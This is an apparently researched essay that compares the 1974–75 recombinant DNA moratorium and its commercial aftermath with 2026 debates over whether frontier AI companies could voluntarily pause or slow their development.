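# Commercial stakes and voluntary restraint: frontier AI compared with recombinant DNA in the 1970s

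## The 1974 moratorium, frontier AI and the argument from money

In the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, molecular biologists agreed to postpone certain gene-splicing experiments until they better understood the dangers. The moratorium lasted from July 1974 until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, it was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. After leaders of several artificial intelligence (AI) companies had called for a slowdown in September 2026, Fountain (2026) asked in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, whether they could follow the biologists' example. Many people think money would prevent this. Most of the biologists worked in universities on public grants, whereas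 a handful of companies with large revenues and even larger spending plans build the most capable AI.

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms, usually so that bacteria will copy it. In the early 1970s, they generally cut the DNA with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts at a particular sequence and leaves "sticky" ends that join to matching ends on other pieces. This let them splice a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies separately from its chromosome. Once the plasmid was inside a bacterium, the foreign gene multiplied as the bacterium did. Scientists worried about the method mainly because the usual host, *Escherichia coli*, also lives in the human gut and can pass genes to other bacteria, some of which cause disease.

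### From a halted experiment to the NIH guidelines

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was among the first to splice DNA in this way. His material included DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer in animals. Before he published the work, Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory objected that tumour genes might get into *E. coli* and put laboratory workers at risk. Berg could not rule this out, so he held off. Others went ahead, and by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had used a much easier method than Berg's to put a plasmid carrying a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it went on copying itself.

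Boyer described the method that June at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids. The participants voted to write to the president of the National Academy of Sciences and to make their letter public. In the letter they asked the Academy only to look into the hazards. The call for a moratorium came a year later, from a committee that Berg chaired at the Academy's request. Some histories, including the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, nevertheless date the moratorium from the conference.

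On 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and eight colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, now known as the Berg letter, in *Science*. They asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment. The first was building new plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second was linking DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. For experiments joining ordinary animal DNA to plasmids, they asked only that researchers weigh their plans carefully. All other experiments could go on. Later summaries often describe a moratorium on all recombinant DNA research, which is much broader than what they requested.

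They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to set up an advisory committee and draw up guidelines, and they proposed an international meeting early the next year. They wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and they accepted that colleagues would have to postpone or even abandon worthwhile experiments. Nobody had the power to enforce the request, but Berg and Singer (1995) recalled in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everyone observed it, despite "widespread consternation". Both had helped to organise the Asilomar conference and so had some stake in the story, but the National Library of Medicine's history supports them on this point.

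The meeting took place at the Asilomar Conference Center in February 1975, with about 150 scientists, several lawyers and sixteen journalists. The participants had to decide whether to end the "pause" and, if so, how to resume work with the least risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that they agreed most of the work should go ahead, provided that containment matched each experiment's estimated danger. It set out four levels of containment, from "minimal" (laboratory coats and no eating or smoking at the bench) to "high" (air locks, showers on the way out and treatment of the exhaust air).

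Containment could also be biological. Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, had proposed using bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. Berg later thought this did much to persuade the doubters, because it gave them a practical answer to the fear of escape. A shorter list of experiments stayed off limits, covering DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, genes for toxins, and cultures of more than ten litres where the product might do harm.

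The organisers of the Asilomar conference had hoped to avoid a vote, but the participants insisted on one, and the recommendations passed overwhelmingly, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. James Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the Berg letter, voted against, as did the geneticist Joshua Lederberg.

The Asilomar statement advised scientists on what to do until national bodies had written proper codes. In the United States that took another sixteen months. On 23 June 1976 the director of NIH, Donald Fredrickson, issued guidelines that replaced the Asilomar recommendations and were stricter, as NIH (1976) announced. They prohibited some experiments outright and assigned the rest a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, for instance, on average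 only one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. NIH printed the guidelines in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, on 7 July, so some accounts give June and others July.

The NIH guidelines bound the agency's own laboratories and the researchers it funded, who made up most of the field. An interagency committee then persuaded other federal agencies to require the same of the researchers they funded. The Congressional Research Service (1982), which advises the US Congress, pointed out that none of these requirements were law. A company that spent its own money was free to ignore them.

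### What would count as a pause in AI

An Asilomar-style pause is a short, voluntary, field-wide deferral of named work until rules exist. The 1974 moratorium fits this definition well, although the Berg letter set no end date. Its signers asked colleagues to wait until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to contain them, and the planned conference gave the wait a practical limit. Researchers resumed work in 1975 under interim advice, more than a year before NIH finished its guidelines.

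In AI, the people who would have to defer their work are employed by frontier companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training is a long computation on many specialised chips, in which software adjusts a model's internal settings until it performs well on text, computer code and much else. The company then releases the model, usually by selling access to it.

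University researchers laid much of the groundwork for frontier AI, but they no longer lead the field. *The AI Index*, an annual survey, found that industry produced 90 per cent of notable AI models by 2024. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites this figure and notes that in 2021 the US government spent $1.5 billion on academic AI research outside defence, while Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. Industry's share is probably higher still among frontier models, which are a narrower class than "notable" models.

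For such a company, a pause means stopping the training or release of more capable models for a set time. A slowdown, which the companies call "pacing", means continuing at a deliberately lower speed. People often conflate the two. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic argued the world would benefit from being able "to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. The two options have different practical problems. Outsiders can in principle establish whether a company started a particular training run during a pause. To establish that it is going slowly, they need to estimate how fast it would otherwise have gone. The biologists chose a narrow pause. It stopped work at laboratories that were about to splice a tumour virus into a plasmid, but the National Library of Medicine's history says only that the moratorium briefly slowed progress in the field as a whole.

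The other distinction is between unilateral restraint, by one company, and joint restraint, by several rivals. The 1970s had an example of each. Berg acted alone when he set aside his own experiment, and Cohen and Boyer moved ahead quickly with theirs. In 1974 Cohen and Boyer joined Berg and other leading people in the field in signing the letter, and the experiments stopped.

In June 2026, Anthropic declined to call for an immediate unilateral pause, arguing that one company's stopping would change little except who leads the field. According to Quartz (2026), it said a credible slowdown would require several well-funded companies at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions, and each to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The Berg letter appealed to scientists in every country but made no provision for checking whether they complied. OpenAI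 took a different position the same week, arguing that democratic governments should set the rules, rather than private companies on their own.

### Berg's warning

The best-known statement of the argument from money comes from Berg. In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, which Grace quotes, he drew a lesson from Asilomar for all of science. When a new technology raises concerns, he argued, scientists at publicly funded institutions should find common cause with the wider public, as early as possible, about how to regulate it. If they wait until company scientists make up most of the field, he warned, "it will simply be too late."

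Berg was writing there about regulation and who could work it out with the public. The claim that a field full of company scientists cannot pause goes beyond what he wrote, but it is a natural extension, since the work on rules began with the pause in 1974. He and Singer had already given part of the reason in 1995, when they wrote that the new ties between universities and the biotechnology industry "challenge our ability to maintain the openness and trust" on which basic research depends.

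In its strongest form, the argument is that the people who understood the risk in 1974 were the people doing the work, and they could stop it on their own authority. They could also discuss it in public without an employer's permission. There was already some commercial interest. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that Stanford filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. But there was no product yet, and no investor was waiting for one. A company scientist may see the same danger, but the knowledge belongs to the employer, and the people with the power to stop the work have paid for it to continue and have competitors. When most of a field works like this, the scientists who would want to stop it no longer can. If the argument is sound, and if the figure of 90 per cent is even roughly the right measure of dominance,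 it was already too late by 2024 for AI scientists to stop the work as biologists had in 1974.

The British astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace also quotes, shared the worry but stopped short of saying it was too late. He wrote in 2003 that a voluntary consensus like Asilomar's "would be far harder to achieve today", because the research community had grown and commercial pressure had sharpened competition. The two claims differ partly because "money" stands for several different obstacles, and each needs its own evidence.

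One argument against a voluntary pause is that the sums at stake in AI are too large for anyone to stop, regardless of who would bear the cost. The AI buildout is the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, and roughly 40 per cent of the stock market depends on it, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The biologists of 1974 had nothing comparable to lose.

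A separate argument is that the decision belongs to those who own the company or answer for its finances, whatever its scientists think. *It is time for a New Deal for mathematics* (2026), an essay on the relations between mathematicians and the AI industry, contains a recent version of this claim: once ideas pass into the world of business and venture capital, the scientists behind them "lose a say in how they are implemented". The argument could apply even to a start-up with ten employees and very little money, as long as someone other than the scientists controls it.

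The argument about rivalry is that whoever stops loses to those who carry on. Fountain calls the slowdown a collective action problem, in which no one wants to slow down unless everyone does. The Axios headline calls it a prisoner's dilemma, which is a harsher diagnosis because each party does better by racing even when all the others hold back. Fountain's description allows for a company that would gladly slow down if its rivals did.

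One of the three claims can be false while another is true. A company with no competitors would still have enormous bills to pay. Scientists who controlled their own company could still be afraid of losing their lead. Rivalry also does not require money, since university laboratories on public grants race each other to publish.

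## What stopping cost molecular biologists in 1974 and 1975

A biologist who complied with the Berg letter lost some time and risked being beaten by a rival, but lost almost no money. The pause lasted about seven months, from the letter to the end of the Asilomar conference, which was long for such a fast-moving field. Cohen and Boyer had a working method by March 1973, about four months after they first discussed working together at a meeting in Hawaii.

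The pause affected some signers more than others. David Baltimore, one of the signers, set aside studies of poliovirus that used the new technique, according to *An Absolute Good?* (2025) in the Science History Institute's magazine, Distillations. Cohen's work on plasmids that carry antibiotic resistance was close to the first type of deferred experiment, and Berg's interest in tumour viruses clearly fell under the second. But several signers had also joined fruit-fly DNA to plasmids or bacterial viruses, and the group asked only for careful thought before experiments of that kind.

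Grace found that biologists tended to think their own experiments were safe while agreeing that other people's might not be, which Berg himself attributed to self-interest. She also found that the signers kept their list short partly so that colleagues would accept it. That is one reason biologists gave up little by pausing.

For most molecular biologists, the pause ended promptly. The day after the Asilomar conference, an NIH advisory committee adopted interim rules based on the conference statement, and federally funded laboratories could start again. Others had to wait longer because the Asilomar recommendations kept some experiments off limits. Stanley Falkow, a microbiologist who worked on plasmids, complained that the strictest prohibitions fell on people who worked with microorganisms. He thought virologists had too much influence on the discussion.

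### Salaries, grants and other work

Biologists' funding continued because it did not depend on any one experiment. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, described how American biology had grown since the war on public funds, which went mainly to individual scientists whose proposals panels of other scientists had judged. Such a grant usually supports several years of work. A biologist who paused one experiment still drew a salary, employed the same technicians and had plenty of other experiments to do. No investor expected a return by a certain date. The historian Doogab Yi, who followed Berg's laboratory through these years in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, mentions nobody who lost a post or a grant by complying.

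Janet Mertz's work is a good example of how much else there was to do. She was the graduate student in Berg's laboratory whose planned SV40 experiment had alarmed Pollack in 1971. She gave up the experiment and turned her dissertation to other questions about the virus. Then, in 1972, she and Ronald Davis, a young Stanford professor, found that the restriction enzyme EcoRI leaves sticky ends on any DNA it cuts. Cohen and Boyer built their method on this discovery.

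Some biologists thought patients would suffer most. In January 1973, at an earlier Asilomar meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses, Francis Black of Yale argued that safety precautions would use up grant money and delay the control of cancer. He was prepared to accept five or ten deaths among the people exposed if the research saved many more lives. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that nobody had documented any harm to public health from recombinant DNA, which in hindsight strengthens Black's case. But they also recalled that the experiments were harder than they had looked, so useful products took longer than anyone had expected and became common only from the mid-1980s. Compared with that delay, a seven-month pause on a few types of experiment probably made little difference to patients.

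### What Berg lost by stopping alone

Scientists compete mainly for priority, the credit for being first. Berg's laboratory had already lost a lot of that credit by stopping on its own before the moratorium.

In October 1971 David Jackson, a postdoctoral fellow there, joined SV40 DNA to a bacterial plasmid, making the first DNA molecule from two unrelated species. That winter Berg suspended the next step, putting such molecules into living cells. By June 1972 Mertz had made similar molecules far more efficiently with EcoRI. At a Cold Spring Harbor meeting that August, somebody asked whether she had tried them in *E. coli*, and she answered that she had destroyed them in an autoclave, a steam steriliser. Yi thinks she had a very real chance of being the first person to clone a gene (have bacteria copy it).

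Cohen and Boyer were the first to put recombinant DNA into *E. coli*, using plasmids and no animal virus. Then John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with them to put frog DNA into the bacterium, and did not tell Berg until they had finished. Berg was upset because he regarded the frog experiment as the first real demonstration of cloning, and it had been done without him although his laboratory had developed much of the technique.

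A similar experiment with less alarming material was enough to overtake Berg, and other scientists were also planning the experiment he had given up. Time's *Doomsday* reported that Berg was shocked that some of the people who wrote asking for plasmids wanted to insert the same type of tumour virus he had renounced two years earlier. By 1974 he had good evidence that his restraint had lost his laboratory its lead without preventing the experiment for long.

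The moratorium changed this, because rivals now stopped together. Tumour virologists who waited lost seven months, but so did their competitors, so their relative positions hardly changed. Like Berg earlier, they could still fall behind researchers who worked on frogs or flies, but only while the pause lasted. Cheating would also have brought little reward, because scientists get credit for discoveries by publishing them, and publishing a deferred experiment would have revealed the breach. This made the moratorium partly self-policing, even though nobody inspected laboratories. This deterrent would have worked less well against a company that could profit from a result while keeping it secret.

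### The funder and the profession

The field was small enough for its leaders to know one another. According to Distillations, about 150 scientists from sixteen countries attended Asilomar. Attendance at an invited conference is a poor measure of a field's size, but Fredrickson also gives the impression that the field was small. He describes about half a dozen highly productive British laboratories, mostly funded by the Medical Research Council, a few centres in France, and a larger number in the United States, from Boston to southern California.

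The best figure for public funding comes from March 1977, two years after Asilomar. An audience member at a National Academy of Sciences forum asked Fredrickson who was planning the research, and he estimated on the spot that federal agencies were probably responsible for at least 90 per cent of the recombinant DNA work in the country (Fredrickson 1977, *An Overview of the Role of NIH and Other Federal Agencies*). The three agencies supporting it at the time were NIH, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Agriculture. The public share is unlikely to have been lower in 1974, since Genentech did not yet exist.

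NIH was the main funder of recombinant DNA research, so it could withhold money from almost anyone in the American field who broke its rules, and it also funded some leading European laboratories. It used its power to withhold money, which no public body has over frontier AI companies, to enforce the 1976 guidelines. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that it was a conflict of interest for an agency to regulate research that it also mainly funded, but combining the two roles made the rules effective.

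During the moratorium, though, NIH had no rule to enforce. Grace gives the funders much of the credit for making the later guidelines stick, but points out that biologists observed the moratorium just as universally without any enforcement. In 1974, they could only have worried about losing funds in the future. The Berg letter had asked NIH to draw up guidelines, so a biologist who ignored it could expect their next grant application to go to an agency that was writing rules on the subject. Other molecular biologists would judge the application, and some of them might well have supported the letter. It is impossible to know how many people thought this far ahead.

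Pressure from colleagues was more immediate. The historian Sheldon Krimsky, whom Grace quotes, wrote that the list of signers "reads like a Who's Who in molecular biology". Some signers also held materials needed for the experiments. Cohen had the plasmid that he and Boyer had used, and Boyer's laboratory was a major source of EcoRI. Berg had been getting calls from scientists who wanted materials for what he remembered as "some kind of horror experiment". When he asked about the dangers, he found that they had not thought about them. Anyone who had to ask a signer for supplies would have found it awkward to break the moratorium. But Berg later told Grace that the reagents were on sale commercially, so the signers did not control the whole supply.

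### Compliance without agreement

Nobody was checking, so a breach of the moratorium could have gone unnoticed if it was never published. But if anyone had published a deferred experiment, the many scientists who disliked the moratorium would surely have pointed to it.

Resentment was strong even among the signers. Watson was soon calling himself a "jackass" for having signed, and later dismissed the episode as a silly emotional response that scientists should be ashamed of. Boyer remembered the conference as a nightmare of accusations and shouting that kept him awake. Cohen described an almost religious fervour and a "steam roller", and said it was the first time he had seen scientists afraid to speak their minds about a scientific question. Henry Bourne, who wrote a history of the period, concluded from these accounts that some participants had voted for the recommendations out of fear.

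Cohen and Boyer made their complaints years later, and both had disliked how the conference treated their work. They were also complaining about the meeting, and the pause itself had been quieter. But if eminent scientists were afraid to dissent openly at Asilomar, less eminent ones probably felt something similar the previous autumn. Biologists who thought the danger imaginary complied along with those who took it seriously, so universal compliance is not evidence that they all agreed.

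### Patents and companies

The biologists of 1974 had some commercial interests. In 1969 Peter Lobban, a graduate student in the same Stanford department as Mertz, proposed splicing genes into bacteria so that they would make useful substances such as human hormones. In May 1974, two months before the Berg letter, the *New York Times* reported on the frog experiment and the prospect of "bacterial factories" producing insulin for diabetics. Lederberg predicted that the technique might completely change how the drug industry made insulin and antibiotics. Boyer was considering hormones as products that year.

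Companies were interested too. Cetus, a young biotechnology firm in Berkeley, already existed, and Cohen became one of its scientific advisers. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025), by the biologist and historian Matthew Cobb, lists researchers from the drug companies Merck and Searle and from General Electric among those at the conference. Cobb's *Money and murder* (2025) also mentions representatives of government agencies. In his account, the idea of making money from recombinant DNA "merely hovered in the air", and nobody debated it.

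Stanford had the largest commercial interest. Niels Reimers, who licensed the university's inventions, read the *New York Times* article and approached Berg and Cohen. Berg had reservations about patenting academic work. Cohen hesitated, but agreed after Reimers argued that universities should not leave the profits of basic research to private industry. Cohen submitted the form describing the invention on 24 June 1974, a month before the Berg letter appeared with his name on it. American law allowed inventors one year from first publication to file for a patent, and the first Cohen-Boyer paper had come out in November 1973. Stanford therefore filed in November 1974, while the moratorium was in force.

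Stanford's lawyer asked the co-authors of the cloning papers to sign away any claim to be inventors. Two of them, Morrow and Robert Helling, refused. In January 1975 Morrow wrote to Cohen and Boyer to ask how they could patent methods that NIH had mainly paid for. Helling insisted in his own letter that any honest list of inventors would include Mertz, Davis and Morrow. Both letters reached people who were about to go to Asilomar. On 10 February, two weeks before the conference, Reimers reported on his discussions with Stanford's biochemists, who were worried about how it would look to file for a patent while telling other scientists to "go slow". They discussed abandoning the application or handing it to an outside body, but Stanford went ahead.

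Cobb writes that the patent application horrified Berg. Cobb thinks that if the participants had known about it, they would have seen the whole attempt at self-regulation as a way of getting rich quick. Berg kept quiet so that the meeting could go ahead, according to *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar*, the South Seattle Emerald's summary of *Money and murder*. Stanford's lawyers had said in early 1975 that neither inventor would benefit personally, but the same summary puts the eventual revenue from the patent, granted in 1980, at about $255 million for the two universities and the two inventors.

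Yi found that Helling asked Cohen about the patent application at Asilomar and that Cohen refused to discuss it. A *Rolling Stone* reporter described a man there hiding behind his hat, and Cohen later admitted that he was the man. Yi nevertheless concludes that most researchers in the field learned of the patent only after the conference.

Yi criticizes the moratorium as a broad measure that ignored the field's growing commercial motives and demanded sacrifices from its pioneers. His evidence fits Berg's 1971 halt much better than the moratorium. Mertz lost her chance to clone a gene two years before the Berg letter. Morrow took part in the cloning, but Stanford still left him off the patent, so no pause caused his exclusion. Calling the moratorium broad is also odd, because it named only two types of experiment.

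Cobb argues that the time to decide whether to restrict a technology is before it becomes a commercial reality, because once large financial interests are involved it is too late to do much. Berg gave a similar warning in 2008, and the patent gives the argument some support, since publicity about it might well have destroyed the trust on which the conference depended. But the two scientists with the most obvious commercial stake in the technique had both signed the letter. There is also little sign that Cohen used Asilomar to make his patent usable again, because he voted against the recommendations that ended the moratorium.

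Signing did not threaten Cohen and Boyer's patent. They had finished the experiments behind their claims and submitted them for publication before the moratorium began, and filing an application involves no laboratory work. Delaying other people's use of the technique would postpone any royalties, but nobody was paying royalties yet. There was money in the field in 1974, but nobody had to give any of it up to observe the moratorium, so it did not test whether scientists would stop work that was already earning an income.

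### How much the low stakes explain

Low stakes explain why people who thought the moratorium foolish went along with it. Watson complained for seven months but kept his laboratory, his reputation and most of his research. If the moratorium had threatened his institution's main source of income, he would probably have done more than complain.

But low stakes cannot explain why the experiments stopped when they did. Deferring a tumour-virus experiment was no more expensive in the spring of 1974 than in the autumn. Nobody did one in the autumn, although scientists had been asking Berg and Cohen for the materials in the spring. In between, the leading people in the field had asked everyone to stop at once, named the experiments, and promised a meeting early the next year. Berg's own experience supports the same point. The work he gave up alone in 1971 brought in no money either, and he lost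 the lead in his field by giving it up.

Krimsky, as Grace reports, traced the biologists' willingness to act partly to the atomic bomb and the Vietnam War, which had left many scientists feeling responsible for how their work was used. Many also hoped to keep politicians out by regulating themselves, a motive that an AI company might share whatever its revenue. Fear of being sued came too late to explain the moratorium. Several lawyers frightened the scientists into agreeing on rules by warning that they could be personally liable for an accident, but this happened on the last night at Asilomar, when the pause was nearly over.

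The time limit is the least certain part of the explanation. Until the very end of the Asilomar meeting, the organisers did not expect to reach a consensus. If the meeting had broken up without one, the biologists would have faced a pause with no agreed end, and those with students to train and grants to renew would have had much more to lose by waiting. Nobody knows how many would have kept complying.

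## What happened to restraint when gene cloning became a business

In April 1976, fourteen months after the Asilomar conference, Herbert Boyer and the venture capitalist Robert Swanson founded Genentech to make drugs with recombinant DNA. NIH issued its guidelines two months later. Over the next six years, gene-cloning companies won contracts, attracted shareholders and finally put a product on sale, while safety rules stayed in force. We can therefore study how money affects restraint by comparing the same technology before and after it became a business.

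It is a rough test, because the restraint changed along with the commercial stakes. In 1974 biologists agreed not to do certain experiments at all, but from 1976 they could do most experiments if they used the required laboratory and bacteria. The later years can therefore show whether people with money at stake followed slow and inconvenient rules, but not whether a company would have stopped work.

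### The race for insulin

Insulin was an obvious first product. Diabetics injected animal insulin, which often caused allergic reactions, and bacteria carrying the right gene might make the human protein in bulk. Three groups led the race. Howard Goodman and William Rutter directed one at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where Boyer also worked. Walter Gilbert led another at Harvard. The third was Genentech, which had no laboratory of its own and spent $100,000 from the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins on work in Boyer's laboratory.

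The NIH guidelines were a serious obstacle for all three. Scientists worried that DNA taken from a mammal's cells might carry something unwanted, such as a dormant tumour virus. The guidelines therefore required work with human DNA to be done in a P4 laboratory, the highest level of physical containment, and very few of these existed. The university groups began with the rat gene, which required less containment.

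The rules also moved more slowly than the research. According to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, the groups were competing day by day and even hour by hour, while the NIH committee that advised on the guidelines met quarterly.

### The pBR322 breach

The guidelines let researchers use only plasmids that the director of NIH had certified. In January 1977 two were certified for work with mammalian DNA, and neither was very good. Rutter later testified that his group had put off its experiments while it waited for a better one. The group wanted pBR322, which two researchers in Boyer's laboratory had designed to make cloning much easier. Its designers also thought it was safer, because it was less likely to pass from one bacterium to another.

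The advisory committee approved pBR322 in mid-January, but it wanted more data before the director certified it. Boyer called his laboratory from Miami with the news, and a colleague there called Axel Ullrich in Goodman's laboratory. Ullrich, who had been in the United States for six months, did not know that approval and certification were different, and he began cloning the rat insulin gene.

The group learned of the mistake at a laboratory meeting on 4 February. It made no new clones after that but kept growing and examining the existing ones until at least 3 March. By then Ullrich had confirmed that he had the insulin gene, the first cloned from a mammal. Rutter telephoned DeWitt Stetten, a deputy director of NIH, and they agreed that the group would destroy the clones and need not report the matter formally. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. By the group's account, he then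 repeated the work with another plasmid, pMB9, which NIH certified on 18 April. Rutter and Goodman announced their success at a press conference on 23 May and did not mention the first attempt.

Competitors were suspicious because Rutter had sent the results to *Science* only three weeks after NIH certified pMB9. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that a Harvard group was taking considerably longer over similar experiments. The head of NIH's recombinant DNA office apparently first heard of the breach on 9 September, when Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, called to ask about it. Wade's article appeared on 30 September, and the Senate held hearings in November. UCSF and NIH both investigated but punished no one.

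A fuller account came out in the 1990s, after the University of California sued Eli Lilly, which made human insulin, for infringing its patents. Lilly's lawyers obtained the laboratory's notebooks and letters. Gilbert, the group's old rival, testified that the pieces of DNA described in *Science* matched those from the pBR322 clones, including where they started and ended. The trial judge decided in 1995 that the group had published data from the forbidden plasmid under the name of the permitted one. He also cited registered letters in which Rutter and Goodman told each other they were keeping the purified DNA.

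Publication had helped to protect the 1974 moratorium because it would reveal a breach. If the judge was right, that check failed in 1977, since the breach was in the choice of plasmid, which a group could misreport when it published its result.

The judge found that commercial interests "tied closely to Genentech" had driven the group to keep using the pBR322 material, and that Rutter had not been candid when he told the Senate otherwise. The evidence of a commercial motive is strongest from March onwards. On 9 March Goodman told Lilly that he had a rat clone but did not want to say too much. On 12 March he met people from Genentech, who offered him shares, a consultancy, and money for salaries and equipment. His note of a call to the company three days later included the words "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." Genentech therefore seems to have known of the breach about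 six months before NIH's recombinant DNA office did.

But the group had already worked on the clones through February, before the first of these recorded contacts, and ordinary scientific rivalry is enough to explain that. Janet Hopson, a writer who spent 95 days in Boyer's laboratory, found that to the young scientists there "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". The group probably carried on because of the rivalry and had an extra reason to keep quiet because of the money.

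In *Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company* (1997), the Federal Circuit accepted that the group appeared to have used pBR322. But it overturned the ruling that this breach made the patent unenforceable, because a patent examiner would not have cared which plasmid the group used. The university's claims failed for other reasons, including that its 1977 patent described only the rat gene and not the human one.

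The breach also put no one in danger. Tests completed in May 1977 showed that pBR322 was among the safest plasmids available, and NIH certified it in July. Cook-Deegan treats the breach as inadvertent, which is fair for January but generous for the weeks after 4 February.

He knows of only one other real violation of the NIH guidelines in this period, and it was much worse. In July 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with a blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He did not have his university's permission, and he had told both patients that he would not use recombinant DNA. Cook-Deegan reports that Cline wanted to keep his ideas from scientific competitors, but does not mention a company. Cline resigned as head of his department and lost several grants.

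A Harvard case also suggests how much the grants mattered. Charles Thomas had helped to write the guidelines but openly called the dangers "imaginary". After an environmental group discovered that NIH had no signed agreement on file for his work, his recombinant DNA grants were put on hold for five months. Investigators concluded that he had followed the safety rules all along.

### Genentech's synthetic gene and Harvard's trip to England

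Genentech got round the rules on human DNA by using synthetic DNA instead. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Boyer did not want to work in a P4 laboratory. In February 1977 he turned to Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, specialists in synthetic DNA at the City of Hope, a hospital in southern California, who agreed to build him an insulin gene from chemicals. Scientists already knew the order of insulin's amino acids, so a chemist could work out a DNA sequence that would code for them and assemble it piece by piece. Such a gene could not carry an unknown virus, and the strictest rules did not apply to it.

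Riggs said many years later that the recombinant DNA controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". The team practised on somatostatin, a hormone much smaller than insulin, and announced in December 1977 that it had cloned a somatostatin gene. By September 1978 it had bacteria making human insulin.

Gilbert's group kept to natural DNA. Its city council had halted some recombinant DNA research for several months in 1976 and 1977, after Harvard applied to build a containment laboratory. In 1978 the group took its material to a P4 laboratory in England, but cloned only the rat gene there. By then Gilbert was a founder of the company Biogen.

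A university group had reasons to prefer the natural gene that did not apply to a company. *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995) includes a case study arguing that university researchers must weigh a commercial application against training students and answering general scientific questions, which firms do not have to do. A synthetic gene reveals little about how natural genes work, but Genentech wanted a protein it could sell.

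Yi thinks that without Asilomar the race might have ended differently. If so, the rules succeeded in pushing the most commercial of the three groups towards the least hazardous method. Genentech gave up nothing by complying, though, because the safer method was also its quickest way to a product. Restraint was harder for a company when it wanted to grow its bacteria in large tanks.

### The bills of 1977

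In 1977 many members of Congress wanted to extend the NIH guidelines to companies, or to replace them with something stricter. Distillations counts sixteen bills to regulate the research by 1978, while the National Library of Medicine counts at least twelve between 1976 and 1979. Fredrickson's staff at NIH drafted the first and mildest bill, a temporary measure that would have replaced local rules with federal ones. Representative Richard Ottinger of New York proposed prison terms and fines of up to $50,000 for breaking the NIH guidelines. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a national commission of eleven members, most of them not scientists, to regulate and license laboratories.

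University scientists led the opposition to legislation. Harlyn Halvorson, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology, organised much of the lobbying. Berg told Congress that controls on the content and methods of research would drive young people out of the field, and Cohen also campaigned against legislation. Members of the Gordon Conference had first written to the National Academy of Sciences about the hazards in 1973, but in June 1977, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, 137 delegates signed a letter opposing Kennedy's bill.

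In October 1977 The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* reported that the campaign against Kennedy's bill had persuaded him to withdraw his support. The article, which was hostile to the campaigners, claimed that junior faculty at Harvard risked their careers if they objected to tenured colleagues' research. It quoted the biologist Ursula Goodenough, who had dropped out of the debate because "all of us were feeling very pressured". Critics of the research were now complaining of pressure in its favour, whereas in 1975 some scientists had complained that the pressure at Asilomar was all towards caution.

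None of the bills became law. Cook-Deegan lists several reasons: the NIH committee was working and had added non-scientists, experts increasingly thought the hazards were small, and the first cloned genes drew attention to the benefits. He also suspects that news of the UCSF breach in the spring of 1977 might have changed the outcome, because opponents of the bills were arguing that scientists could regulate themselves. The secrecy may have protected the whole field as well as the laboratory. Wade's article came out at about the time Kennedy changed his mind, and the hearings in November did not revive the bill.

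Money does not easily explain the lobbying. Genentech had barely begun, and most of the scientists who fought the bills were defending their freedom to do research on public grants. Like any scientist, they had a personal interest in the result, but for most of them it was not yet financial.

### Why companies followed rules that did not bind them

The defeat of the bills left companies legally free to ignore NIH, but the most important ones cooperated. Genentech and Lilly sent NIH their plans for large-scale production, and NIH added a section on voluntary compliance to its guidelines in 1980. A company could submit a project to the advisory committee as a university did, and the committee could meet in private to consider trade secrets.

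The most important limit for a manufacturer was on volume. The NIH guidelines turned Asilomar's ten-litre limit on risky cultures into a general ceiling, with exceptions for DNA whose sequence and safety researchers had carefully established. The NIH director could permit larger volumes case by case. Ten litres is enough for an experiment but far too little to supply diabetics, so a company that respected the limit could not sell anything until NIH agreed.

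*Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology*, a 1983 article in *Science*, notes that work on the product began before there were any federal rules for large-scale production. Lilly could have built its tanks first and defended the decision later, but it chose to wait for permission. This is the best evidence in this history that a company held back when nobody could legally force it to.

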